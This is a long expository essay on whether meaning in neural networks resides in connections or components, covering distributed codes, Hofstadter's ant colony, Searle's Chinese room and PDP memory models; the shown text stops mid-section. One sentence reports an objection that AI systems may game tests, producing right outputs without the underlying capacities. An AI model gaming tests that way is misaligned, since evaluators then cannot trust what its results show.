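# Emergent Meaning in Neural Networks: Whether Meaning Lies in Connections or in Components

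## What "meaning in the connections" could mean

A neural network is a system of many simple elements joined by connections of different strengths. The brain is one, and artificial neural networks, which run as software, underlie most current work in artificial intelligence. A person can think about chimpanzees, and a language model can answer questions about them, but usually no single part of either network stands for chimpanzees and nothing else. A concept is usually spread over many elements, each of which usually takes part in many concepts. This is the basis for a popular slogan, that meaning lies in the connections and not in the components. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about this for more than forty years, partly because the slogan combines at least four different claims.

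The answer matters in practice to interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the aim of the field's "mechanistic" branch as uncovering the causal mechanisms that explain how a network works. If single parts have no meaning, inspecting them one by one will not explain the network, and researchers need to inspect something else.

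### Units, weights and training

Each element, or unit, holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a strength, its weight, which can be positive or negative. A unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. It usually then adjusts the sum, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, for instance by setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold. All units do much the same arithmetic, so the difference between a network that recognises faces and one that reads text aloud must lie mainly in the weights.

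An example network has three units, with A and B feeding C. The weight from A to C is 0.3, the weight from B to C is 0.5, and C's activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. If A and B both have activation 1, C has activation 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The list of activations at that moment, (1, 1, 0.8), is the network's activation pattern, or vector.

Training sets the weights of a large network by running examples through it and changing each weight slightly after each one. Suppose C should be 1 when A and B are both 1, but it is 0.2 short. A simple learning rule changes each weight by a quarter of the error, times the activation of the sending unit. Both weights rise by 0.05, to 0.35 and 0.55, and the next answer is 0.9. Suppose a second example requires C to be 0 when A is 1 and B is −1. The current weights give 0.35 − 0.55 = −0.2, so the same rule moves A's weight up to 0.40 and B's down to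 0.50. The second answer improves to −0.1, and the first is still 0.9. After enough repetitions of both examples, both weights settle at 0.5, which gives the right answer in each case.

Neither weight is the memory of either lesson. Push A's weight up to 0.7 and both answers go wrong, each by 0.2.

These two lessons do not interfere with each other because their input patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. Most lessons overlap more. Connectionism is the school that explains thought with networks of this sort. Three of its founders, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), wrote in *Distributed Representations* that a large network copes with overlap by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The small changes add up for the pattern the network is learning because they all push the same way, but they mostly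 cancel for unrelated patterns, where some help and others hinder. Modern networks have billions of weights and many layers of "hidden" units between input and output, and a procedure called backpropagation works out which way to move each weight.

### One unit each, or one pattern each

A network can code four animals with a local representation, which gives each animal its own unit. It can also code them as patterns over a smaller set of shared units, here X, Y and Z. In a distributed representation like this, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

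| Animal | Local code (four units) | Distributed code (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Salmon | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| Trout | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |

In the local code, the one active unit identifies the animal. In the distributed code, unit X is active for both apes, so "ape" would be a fair label for it. Unit Y is active for chimpanzees and salmon, so it has no obvious label.

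The two codes also behave differently when the network learns something. Hinton and colleagues use the fact that chimpanzees like onions. The network gets a new output unit for liking onions, with all its incoming weights at zero. In the local code, learning the fact raises the weight from the chimpanzee's unit to 1, and the output for gorillas stays at 0. In the distributed code, learning it raises the weights from the two active units, X and Y, to 0.5 each, so the output for chimpanzees is 1. Gorillas share X, so their output is 0.5, although no example mentioned them. Salmon share Y, so their output is also 0.5. The guess is reasonable for gorillas but bad for salmon. Hinton and colleagues point out that both results come from the same effect, which is called generalization when it helps and interference when it harms. Three units are too few to avoid the salmon problem, but thousands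 leave room for patterns that overlap mainly where the animals are alike.

Training can also correct the guess about gorillas. If the network is next taught that gorillas do not like onions, training lowers the weight from X, and the fact about chimpanzees then depends mainly on Y, which the two apes do not share.

Local codes can imitate some of this if activation spreads from the chimpanzee's unit to the units of similar animals, and Hinton and colleagues concede that the two schemes then become hard to distinguish. But the spreading has to be added as an extra mechanism, whereas shared units generalize without one. Training also seems to produce shared patterns without anyone designing them. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk in 1987 to read English aloud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed two characteristic patterns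 for vowels and consonants, each spread across all the hidden units, rather than a separate unit for each category.

The term "distributed" is somewhat ambiguous. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes a distinction that the philosopher Tim van Gelder drew in 1991. He called a code "extended" if it uses many units per item and "superposed" if different items use the same units or weights. A code that gives each of four animals its own three units is extended but not superposed. Losing one unit need not erase an animal, but nothing learned about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas, because the two share no units. Van Gelder thought superposition was the property that mattered, and the interesting arguments about meaning do depend on it.

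### Vehicle and content

"Where is the meaning?" can be a question about a representation's vehicle or its content. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defines the vehicle as the physical state or structure that carries the content. The content is how that state represents things to be. Her example is an adding machine with a physical state for 2, another for 3, and a mechanism by which those two states cause a third, which stands for 5. The states are vehicles and the numbers are their contents. In the table above, the pattern (1, 1, 0) is a vehicle, and its content is chimpanzee.

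A person who asks where the meaning is may want to know whether the vehicle is a unit, a pattern or something else in the network. Or they may want to know what makes the vehicle stand for chimpanzees and not for hairy things or zoo animals, and part of that answer may lie outside the network. People can agree on the vehicle and still disagree about the content. Egan describes a long dispute over the state in a frog's brain that makes it flick its tongue. The philosophers are all talking about the same state, but they have variously proposed that it represents flies, frog food, or small dark moving things.

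Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" with the same ambiguity. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes something in the picture, such as a dog's snout.

There is also no agreed test for when an internal state has content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing views by how much they require. On the loosest view, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter views require that the information be useful, that it be in a form the rest of the system could use, or that the system actually use it. Whether a single unit has a meaning can therefore depend on which view is used. X carries the information that the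 animal is an ape, which is enough on the loosest view. On the strictest view, whether X represents this depends on what the rest of the network does with X.

### Four claims in one slogan

With these terms in place, the slogan comes apart into four claims.

- The storage claim: what a network has learned is in its weights, and each weight serves many items.
- The coding claim: what carries a meaning is a pattern over many units, not a single unit.
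- The relational claim: what a representation means depends on its relations to other representations.
- The level claim: meaning exists only at a higher level of organisation than the simplest parts.

Storage and coding both concern vehicles and are easy to confuse, but storage concerns weights, which persist, while coding concerns activation patterns, which come and go. Hinton and colleagues write that inactive patterns "do not exist anywhere"; the weights only allow the network to re-create them. The philosopher Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, likewise distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the activation vectors that pass through it.

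The three-unit network satisfies the storage claim and fails the coding claim, at least at its output: both weights serve both lessons, but C alone carries the answer. A larger case is the Jets and Sharks network in *The Appeal of PDP*, the 1986 chapter in which McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton introduced "parallel distributed processing", their name for the connectionist approach. It covers 27 members of two imaginary gangs, with one unit for each person and one for each property, such as being a burglar or being in one's twenties. Switch on the unit for the name "Lance", and activation travels to Lance's own unit and from there to the units for his gang, age, schooling, marital status and occupation. Lance's unit contains no copy of these facts. They are in the connections, although the code is as local as a code can be. (The fit with the storage claim is only partial here, since the connection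 between Lance and "burglar" mostly serves Lance.)

An ordinary database can do the reverse, using a distributed code without distributed storage. It could store the pattern (1, 1, 0) for chimpanzees at one address and (1, 0, 1) for gorillas at another, and copy each out when needed.

The relational claim is about content, and it can hold without any distributed code. If we swapped all the connections of Lance's unit with those of Ken's, the unit that stood for Lance would stand for Ken, because nothing about the unit itself made it stand for Lance. Someone can also accept distributed codes and reject the relational claim. On one family of theories that Egan discusses, an internal state means cat if cats cause it and certain further conditions hold. Even if that state were a pattern over a thousand units, its resemblance to the pattern for dogs would not affect its meaning.

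The best-known illustration of the level claim is Douglas Hofstadter's ant colony, where teams of ants carry meaning and single ants do not. The coding claim does not imply it. The four animals are patterns over X, Y and Z, so the coding claim is true of them, but if X means "ape", then a single unit has a meaning too and the level claim is false. *The Appeal of PDP* allows that the units of a distributed model may correspond to basic concepts or may mean nothing individually. The level claim can also hold without the coding claim. On a printed page, words have meaning and single letters do not, but each word sits in its own place, so there is no shared storage.

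The level claim also has very little content until somebody specifies the bottom level. Lance's unit means Lance, but the transistors of the computer that runs the network mean nothing, so even a defender of classical symbols (discrete tokens with fixed meanings that rules combine) can accept the level claim about transistors. The claim is worth arguing over only when it is about units.

### Weak and strong emergence

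A property that a whole has and its parts lack is often called emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as combining dependence and autonomy, in that the whole depends on its parts yet has features and behaviour of its own. The important distinction is between weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent property belongs to no part but follows from the parts and their interactions, while a strongly emergent property would not follow even from complete knowledge of both.

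A traffic jam is weakly emergent because it follows from all the cars and the way each driver brakes for the one ahead, though no single car is a jam. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau imagines a jam that starts with a transit strike and makes a whole office late for work. Everyone would still have been late if different cars had been on the road, because the strike pushed traffic density past a critical level. So the jam has an explanation at its own level, even though it consists only of cars.

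*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses a narrower definition than the one just given. It counts a property as emergent only if the only way to derive it from the parts is to simulate them step by step. Being a circle doesn't qualify. No single point has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a centre can see at once that they form a circle. The behaviour of a certain five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, does qualify. The pattern keeps changing for 1,103 steps and then settles down, and Bedau knew of no way to find that out except to run it. The broader definition covers both cases and is enough for most questions about meaning.

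Bedau considers strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and finds no science that uses it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, is more open to it and thinks consciousness is one clear case. But he too lists connectionist networks among the systems whose emergent properties can be deduced from lower-level facts, though perhaps with great difficulty. This is hard to dispute for an artificial network's behaviour, since anyone who has the weights and the input can calculate every activation and output, as the computer does. The level claim therefore requires only weak emergence.

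If a pattern means chimpanzee partly because chimpanzees cause it, nobody could work out its meaning from the weights alone, however well they knew them. Meaning would still not be strongly emergent, because it would follow from facts about the network together with facts about chimpanzees.

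## Hofstadter's ant colony: meaning as a property of large-scale patterns

The best-known argument for the level claim is "Ant Fugue", a dialogue in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist, and the book is about how a mind can come out of parts that have no minds. In the dialogue, an Anteater tells Achilles, a Tortoise and a Crab about his friend Aunt Hillary, who is an ant colony. He eats her ants, but he also talks to her, and he says she enjoys his company even though every ant in her is terrified of him.

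### How Aunt Hillary talks

The Anteater and the colony converse through trails. He draws lines in damp ground with a stick, ants begin to follow them, and after a while new trails form elsewhere. When a new trail is complete, he reads it as the colony's reply and draws his next line. Achilles concludes that the colony must contain some very clever ants. The Anteater tells him that all of them are "as dumb as can be", and that mistaking an ant for the colony is like mistaking a tree for a forest.

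Achilles then asks how randomly wandering ants can add up to a thought. The Anteater first cites "the regularity of statistics", meaning that one ant's path is unpredictable but thousands of ants produce steady overall trends, such as trails. He then adds that group tasks depend on a threshold. When a few ants start a task, such as moving food, they attract others. If too few join, the effort stops. Above a critical number, more and more ants join and form a team that works on a single project, although no ant organises the team or knows that it exists.

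This does not satisfy Achilles, who makes a good objection. Order also comes out of chaos in a gas, as molecules bounce off each other, but the result is only a volume, a pressure and a temperature, and a gas cannot hold a conversation. The Anteater replies, in the main step of the argument, that we can explain a gas by averaging over its molecules, with no structure in between. A colony has several layers of structure between the ants and the whole, and nobody can make sense of what it does without going through them.

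The layers begin with castes, kinds of ant that specialise in different jobs. The caste distribution, which is how the castes are spread through the colony at a given moment, changes with events. When the Anteater turns up, frightened ants rush about, and the new distribution reflects his presence. The Anteater describes this as knowledge that the colony has gained, although no ant has it.

The next level consists of signals, which are teams that carry specialists from one part of the colony to another. A signal forms when enough ants come together, travels some distance, and breaks up where the colony needs its members. The ants have no destination, and each meanders with its teammates until it feels like stopping. Only somebody looking at the whole colony would say the team had responded to a need.

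Teams can also have other teams as members, and Hofstadter calls the teams near the top of this hierarchy symbols. He compares symbols to words and signals to letters, since words carry meaning and letters do not. But words on a page are passive and mean something only because they set off active symbols in a reader's brain. Active symbols trigger one another without a reader, and the caste distribution determines which can trigger which. According to the Anteater, a symbol gets its meaning from this triggering, and a signal has no meaning because it plays no such part.

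Aunt Hillary's ants used to make up a different colony, a mathematician called Johant Sebastiant Fermant. When a flash flood scattered them, every ant survived by climbing onto floating sticks, but the flood destroyed the colony's caste distribution, and the ants had no way to restore it. Over the following months they settled into a new organisation, Aunt Hillary, who has none of Fermant's traits. The same ants in a new organisation therefore made somebody else, whereas Aunt Hillary stays the same as old ants die and new ones take their places.

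The Anteater insists that Aunt Hillary, the colony, is not more than the sum of her ants. She is one particular kind of sum, and Fermant was another. That makes her weakly emergent, since anyone who knew every ant's position, caste and habits could in principle work out the next trail. But they would have no idea why that trail came next, because a list of ants doesn't include what the colony is replying to.

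The dialogue deals with the quarrel between holism and reductionism in the same way. The Crab, a holist, believes that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, and he challenges the Anteater to explain a brain's consciousness in terms of its parts. The Anteater, a reductionist, believes that you understand the whole if you understand the parts and the nature of their sum. He challenges the Crab to show that describing a whole colony explains more than describing its ants, their roles and their relations. A picture in the dialogue shows the word "MU" in huge letters built out of the words "HOLISM" and "REDUCTIONISM". "Mu" is a Zen Buddhist reply that rejects a question's premise, in this case that we have to choose between the two. Explaining why the colony does anything requires describing the colony as well as the ants, but a description of the colony alone leaves out how it manages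 to. The intermediate layers connect the ants to the colony, and neither the Crab's slogan nor the Anteater's mentions them.

### Active symbols in a brain

The chapter that follows the dialogue, "Brains and Thoughts", applies the same scheme to people, with neurons in place of ants. Hofstadter supposes that a brain has a module for each concept and that these modules are its symbols. Each module is a large group of neurons that can lie dormant or become active together.

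| Colony | Brain | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Neuron | Follows simple rules; stands for nothing |
| Signal | Stream of firings between modules | Sets off changes elsewhere; stands for nothing |
| Symbol | Module of many neurons | Stands for something; triggers other symbols |
| Caste distribution | State of all neurons, thresholds and connections | Determines which symbols can trigger which |

Hofstadter writes that "symbols symbolize things, and neurons don't". This is the level claim applied to neurons, which correspond to the units of a network.

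In Hofstadter's account, symbols symbolise because they trigger one another in a way that matches how things go in the world. Suppose someone sees a glass slide off a table. Their symbol for falling glasses triggers their symbol for breaking, which triggers their symbol for sweeping up. Meanwhile, the glass breaks and somebody fetches a broom. If the symbols regularly follow each other roughly as the events do, the symbols mean the events. They can also run ahead of the events, or run through events that never take place, which is how a person imagines things. Hofstadter therefore accepts a version of the relational claim, in which a symbol gets its meaning partly from its links to other symbols, but he ties the whole web of links to the outside world.

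Hofstadter places meaning in symbols, which are components at a higher level than neurons, so he does not accept the popular slogan that meaning lies in connections and not in components. Symbols are large, but they count as components because there are many of them, each stands for something in particular, and they act on one another. The connections between neurons matter because they determine what the symbols are and what each one can trigger.

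Hofstadter leaves open how separate the symbols are. In the simplest case, each symbol would have its own neurons, and the brain would use a local code with modules in place of units. But he also considers that many symbols might share the same neurons and differ only in the pattern and timing of firing, which would be a distributed representation. His claim that meaning is a property of large-scale patterns is compatible with both.

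One objection to this account is that symbols don't cause anything. If neurons cause everything in a brain, "the symbol for falling triggered the symbol for breaking" might be just a loose way of talking. Physics Today's *I Am a Strange Loop*, a review of Hofstadter's later book of that name, describes the "dance of symbols" as a collective effect, like temperature, that disappears at the level of neurons. By the standards of "Ant Fugue", the comparison is only partly right. Neither temperature nor a symbol exists at the lowest level, but temperature is a single average, while symbols are many and trigger one another in an order that matches events elsewhere. A symbol can be a cause in the same way as Bedau's traffic jam, which made an office late and would have done so with different cars. If the symbol for falling triggers the symbol for breaking whichever neurons take part, an explanation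 that mentions the symbols captures something that a list of firings leaves out.

### Numbers stored nowhere

In the chapter before the dialogue, Hofstadter gives two short examples to show that a fact about a system need not be stored in any particular part of it. In the first, two programmers told him that their computer's operating system ran comfortably with up to about 35 users, then suddenly became very slow. He jokingly suggested that they find where the number 35 was stored and change it to 60, but it wasn't stored anywhere. In the second, a sprinter runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds. The time is quite reproducible, but no part of his body contains that number. It results from his build, his reactions and many other things that combine only when he runs.

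The 35-user limit is weakly emergent, and a made-up example shows that it is easy to explain. Suppose the machine has 70 units of fast memory and each user needs 2. With more than 35 users, the machine has to keep moving data to and from a slow disk, so everybody waits. The number 35 is not stored anywhere in the machine, so a programmer who wants to raise the limit has to change what causes it. Raising it to 60, for example, would take 120 units of memory.

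The examples, though, are weaker evidence about meaning than they seem. Nothing in the operating system represents or uses the number 35; people outside infer it from the system's behaviour. Likewise, the sprinter's muscles do not use his time. A symbol in Hofstadter's sense is different because other parts of the system respond to it. The two cases do show that a system can behave in a precise and repeatable way without storing a description of that behaviour. A trained network's skill at some task might be like the sprinter's 9.3 in this respect, but it does not follow that the network's concept of a chimpanzee is.

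### What real colonies do

Aunt Hillary is fiction, and an argument from ants should have some support from actual ants. Mitchell (2005), in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems*, compares the brain with ant colonies and the immune system, and describes how colonies find food and divide up work with nobody in charge. (Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist and a former student of Hofstadter's, with whom she built Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters.)

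The way real ants forage is quite close to what the dialogue describes. In many species, ants set out in random directions, and an ant that finds food lays a trail of a chemical called a pheromone on its way home. The stronger the trail, the more likely other ants are to follow it, and those that find food strengthen it further. An unused trail fades. At any moment, Mitchell writes, the trails and their strengths form a good model of where the food is, but no individual ant has that model.

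The division of work comes from the biologist Deborah Gordon's research on red harvester ants, as Mitchell reports it. The workers forage, maintain the nest, patrol or sort refuse, and the numbers in each job change with conditions. An ant can apparently tell what job another ant has been doing by touching it with its antennae and picking up chemical residues. An idle ant that keeps meeting nest-maintenance workers becomes more likely to take up nest maintenance, and a maintenance worker that meets many foragers returning with seeds becomes more likely to forage. In Hofstadter's mechanism, teams carry specialists to where the colony needs them, whereas Gordon's ants change jobs. But like the caste distribution in Hofstadter's account, the mix of jobs across the colony reflects the colony's circumstances and affects what each ant does next.

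When Gordon placed toothpicks around ant nests, more ants took up nest maintenance and helped clear them away. Older colonies did this more reliably than younger ones, even though the individual ants in both were the same age. Ants presumably cannot teach their offspring anything so complicated, so the colony seems to have learned something that none of its members knew.

Mitchell's less exciting explanation is that older colonies are larger, and an ant that relies on encounters gets better statistics about what the others are doing in a larger colony. Suppose a quarter of all workers are on nest maintenance. An ant that judges by 10 encounters will typically estimate between about 11% and 39%. With 100 encounters, the range narrows to between 21% and 29%, so ants across the colony will respond much more consistently. (These encounter numbers are invented, and only the principle is Gordon's.)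 The steadier response is therefore a property of the colony rather than of any single ant, and the Anteater's "regularity of statistics" accounts for it, but the explanation doesn't require the colony to have stored a lesson.

Mitchell defines self-awareness as information about a system's global state that feeds back to control its low-level components, and by that definition colonies have some. To the objection that "self-regulation" would be a better word, she replies that colonies are probably not conscious in the way brains are, but that the objector must then explain the difference. She also considers who reads the pattern. The Anteater reads the trails in the dialogue, but in a real colony the ants do, each by sampling a small part of the pattern and acting when something passes a threshold. The trails therefore guide ants to food without an outside observer, which answers the suspicion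 that Aunt Hillary's meanings exist only in the Anteater's head.

The analogy fails at higher levels. Real colonies do not converse. A trail tracks current or recent food, and the shift into nest maintenance tracks current mess. Hofstadter's symbols can trigger each other when the things they stand for are absent, which is what makes them useful for thinking. Neither foraging nor job-switching works this way. Trails are also a poor model of distributed representation. Each food source has its own trail, much as each animal in a local code has its own unit, and information about one source is not mixed with information about another. Real ants therefore support the claim that simple parts produce patterns that carry information and control behaviour. They add little to the claim that patterns trigger other patterns and come to stand for things. That claim rests on what we know about brains.

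### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the strongest objection to this kind of view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a year after Hofstadter's book. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argues that he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

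The obvious response, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, boxes and scratch paper does. "Ant Fugue" had already made much the same argument, with ants in the man's place. Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted both pieces in *The Mind's I* (1981), where Hofstadter defended the systems reply. He complained that the story invites readers to identify with a low-level component and then to be surprised at how little it understands. The story also makes the rulebook sound like a few sheets of paper, when rules for fluent conversation about everything would be enormous.

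Searle had already answered the objection that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. He imagined the man memorising the rulebook, doing all the matching in his head, and working outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

This assumes that if a person does not understand something, nothing inside that person does. The assumption fails for some other abilities. A person's visual system calculates distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, though the person may have no idea how to do such a calculation. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is different, so the assumption can't settle the matter.

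Searle has a better argument in the same paper. Even if the memorised rules form a second system in the man's head, alongside the one for English, the two systems differ. The English system includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system includes only the rule that one squiggle follows another. Appealing to higher levels does not answer this objection about content, because a larger pattern of squiggles still does not establish what any of them refers to.

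Hofstadter's second condition, that the symbols match the world, is meant to answer this objection. Rules that let a system answer any question about hamburgers have to reflect facts about them, such as that they go cold, that people eat them, and that customers send back burnt ones. Hofstadter holds that if symbols trigger each other in ways that match these facts, that is enough to make them about hamburgers. Searle thinks the match exists only for somebody who already knows what the squiggles stand for. Connecting the room to cameras and motors would not change his mind, since the man inside would just receive more squiggles. I do not think either side has an argument that the other must accept.

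*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that Searle conflates semantic competence, the ability to handle meanings correctly, with conscious awareness of meaning. His thought experiment persuades us by having us imagine being the man in the room, and that is evidence about awareness. If competence is possible without awareness, the room might handle meanings correctly even though nobody in it is aware of them. This weakens Searle's first argument, but not the one about hamburgers, which concerns what the squiggles refer to and doesn't depend on consciousness.

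Searle agrees with Hofstadter that understanding exists only at a higher level than the neuron. He thinks that brains understand and single neurons do not, and in later work he compared the mind to the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has. The two disagree about whether the right organisation is enough to produce understanding, or whether it also takes the causal powers of living brain tissue.

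### Hofstadter on language models

Only organisation matters in Hofstadter's theory, so the theory always allowed that a machine could have symbols. For decades, though, he doubted that this would happen soon, and large language models shocked him. In *The Atlantic* in 2023 he called them "repellent" and said they glibly rehashed phrases from their training, while a forum post from around the same time is titled *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*.

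Hofstadter states his view most fully in "Is there an 'I' in AI?", a short paper published in May 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* and quoted at length in a blog post by kwnorton in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. He argues that when words "act like" things in the world, they refer to those things and mean them, which he shortens to "Meaning is as meaning does." This applies his 1979 criterion to words instead of groups of neurons. By this criterion, he now concedes that language models mean something, though so far only to a limited degree.

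His evidence comes from small puzzles about objects. He asked a model how to stack a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail. It gave a sensible answer that he thought matched how the world works stunningly well, but then added the nonsensical claim that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop it from rolling off. Mitchell tried something similar on another model, which proposed resting a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Hofstadter writes that such blunders revive his doubt that these systems have concepts at all, a doubt he calls "a huge relief".

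Blunders are the right kind of evidence for Hofstadter, because on his account a bad match means less meaning. But two blunders are only limited evidence about two models' grasp of stacking, and a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Good performance may mislead too. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* considers the objection that AI systems may be especially good at gaming tests, producing the right outputs without the capacities the tests are meant to detect. It judges the objection strongest against the claim that behaviour alone could establish consciousness, and recommends examining a system's architecture as well. Hofstadter's original theory gave a reason to look inside, since it held that symbols were identifiable groups that trigger each other. "Meaning is as meaning does" removes that requirement, or at least leaves it unchecked.

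The paper then moves from meaning to consciousness. Hofstadter sees no clear point where one ends and the other begins, and calls it "a slippery slope". Current systems lack a lifetime of experience and memory of particular episodes, and have at most a limited model of themselves, but he fears that a machine with a real "I" could arrive by 2033. He has been much less receptive to people who think such a machine already exists. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a letter in which Hofstadter tells one of them that he has received dozens of similar emails, all of which treat recursion as a kind of holy grail.

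Those readers may have got the idea from Hofstadter. The central idea of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is the strange loop, in which moving up or down through the levels of a system leads back to the starting point. His main example is a self, which he describes as a brain's model of the world that includes a model of the brain's owner and is changed by what that inner model contains. Many readers concluded that self-reference was the key to intelligence. Aaronson (2026) was one of them, but in September 2026 he declared the idea dead in *LLMs and self-referentiality*. He writes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into any part of them. He argues that models can talk about themselves because they can talk about everything else in their training data, much as computers can run programs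 on their own code although no engineer had to add that ability.

A language model has a kind of loop, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Aaronson dismisses this as ordinary feedback. A reader's comment under *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* adds that the loop is narrow, because the single word fed back carries very little of the activity in the model's inner layers. Aaronson grants that a strange loop might emerge in a model without anyone putting it there, and that Hofstadter never said it had to be engineered. But he doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

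This does not affect the account of meaning in "Ant Fugue", which relies on triggering and a match with the world and needs no loop. It is a bigger difficulty for the 2026 paper. If models acquired meanings from training on text without also acquiring a self, then meaning can exist without an "I", and accepting that models have meanings leads less readily to accepting that they have selves than Hofstadter fears. He could reply that the models did acquire a faint self, but someone would have to find it in the network to support that claim, since good conversation would not be enough evidence.

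## The connectionist view: knowledge stored across many connections

The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton and others, are full of small networks that anybody could run on a computer to see whether they worked. "Ant Fugue" contains no arithmetic, so Aunt Hillary could not be tested this way. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton credit Hofstadter with showing how much there is to learn from the level beneath thoughts, which they set out to model.

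McClelland and colleagues begin their argument with the speed of reading. People read words almost instantly, yet neurons are too slow for the brain to work through a long series of steps for each word. Extra clues also make people faster, whereas a program that checks clues one at a time gets slower with each new clue. As an example, they show a word with ink blots over its letters. Each letter could be any of several, but only one combination makes a word, and readers see it without effort. A network can also find the word if units for all the possible letters work at once, each strengthening the neighbours that fit with it and suppressing those that do not.

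In such a network, the connection strengths affect the result whenever activation passes through them, so there is no separate step of finding and fetching a relevant fact. In the Jets and Sharks network, for example, switching on the unit for "Jet" partly activates the units for all 15 members of the gang, and these pass activation on to the members' properties. The most strongly activated properties are "single", "in his twenties" and "junior high school education". Each belongs to nine Jets, but no Jet has all three. The network can thus describe a typical Jet although nobody stored such a description.

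### Two memories in one set of weights

Each Jet still has his own unit. The claim that knowledge is stored across many connections is clearer in a network without such units, and McClelland and colleagues use one that links the sight of a rose or a steak to its smell. In a smaller version, four units code the sight and two code the smell.

- Rose: the sight (1, 1, −1, −1) should produce the smell (1, −1).
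- Steak: the sight (1, −1, 1, −1) should produce the smell (−1, 1).

Storing the rose starts with multiplying each number in its smell by each number in its sight. This gives a table of eight products, called the outer product, with one entry for each connection. The steak gives a second table in the same way. The two tables are then added, and the sum is divided by 4, the number of sight units.

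| Weights into | Rose's share | Steak's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First smell unit | 0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| Second smell unit | −0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network stores only the sums. When the input is the sight of the rose, the first smell unit receives 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1 and the second receives −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1, which is the smell of the rose. When the input is the sight of the steak, the same weights give −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the smell of the steak. Four weights are zero because the first and fourth sight units have the same values for the rose and the steak, so they cannot help to tell them apart. Storage is called superposed when the same weights hold more than one memory, as the other four do here, each contributing half of one smell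 unit's value in both memories.

Setting one of those four weights to zero, say the 0.5 from the second sight unit to the first smell unit, weakens both memories but erases neither, because every output number keeps the right sign. The rose now produces (0.5, −1) and the steak produces (−0.5, 1). An incomplete input has a similar effect. With the original weights, a rose whose second sight unit is stuck at 0 produces (0.5, −0.5).

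Recall is exact here because the two sights are orthogonal. Suppose instead that the steak looks like (1, 1, 1, −1), which differs from the rose only in the third place. Multiplying the two sights entry by entry and adding the products gives 2, and dividing by 4 gives an overlap of 0.5. Each sight therefore produces its own smell plus half of the other's. The rose gives (1, −1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), and the steak gives (−0.5, 0.5). If the rose and the steak had the same smell, the overlap would have strengthened both memories instead of weakening them.

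An error-correcting rule, like the one that trained the three-unit network, can remove this interference. If it starts from zero weights and runs until the errors vanish, the only nonzero weights are those from the third sight unit to the two smell units, which are −1 and 1. Recall is exact again, and both memories still share both weights. But cutting either weight leaves one smell unit at 0 for both foods. Robustness therefore comes from spreading a memory over many weights, which is van Gelder's other property, extendedness, and superposition alone does not provide it.

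Superposed storage also makes remembering harder to distinguish from making things up. In a network that completes partial patterns, a memory is a pattern that the weights make stable, so the units settle into it when they start in a similar pattern. Storing several patterns can create another stable pattern that never occurred. Hinton and colleagues point out that the person remembering may be unable to tell such a confabulation from a real memory. They count this in the theory's favour because human memory, unlike a filing cabinet, is also reconstructive.

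### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues showed that units that each respond to many things can together make a more precise code than specific units, even though one such unit alone gives little information about which thing is present. Suppose 100 units record the position of a dot in a square. A local code could divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid with one unit for each cell. A dot moving straight across the square would pass through 10 cells, so the code could distinguish 10 positions along its path.

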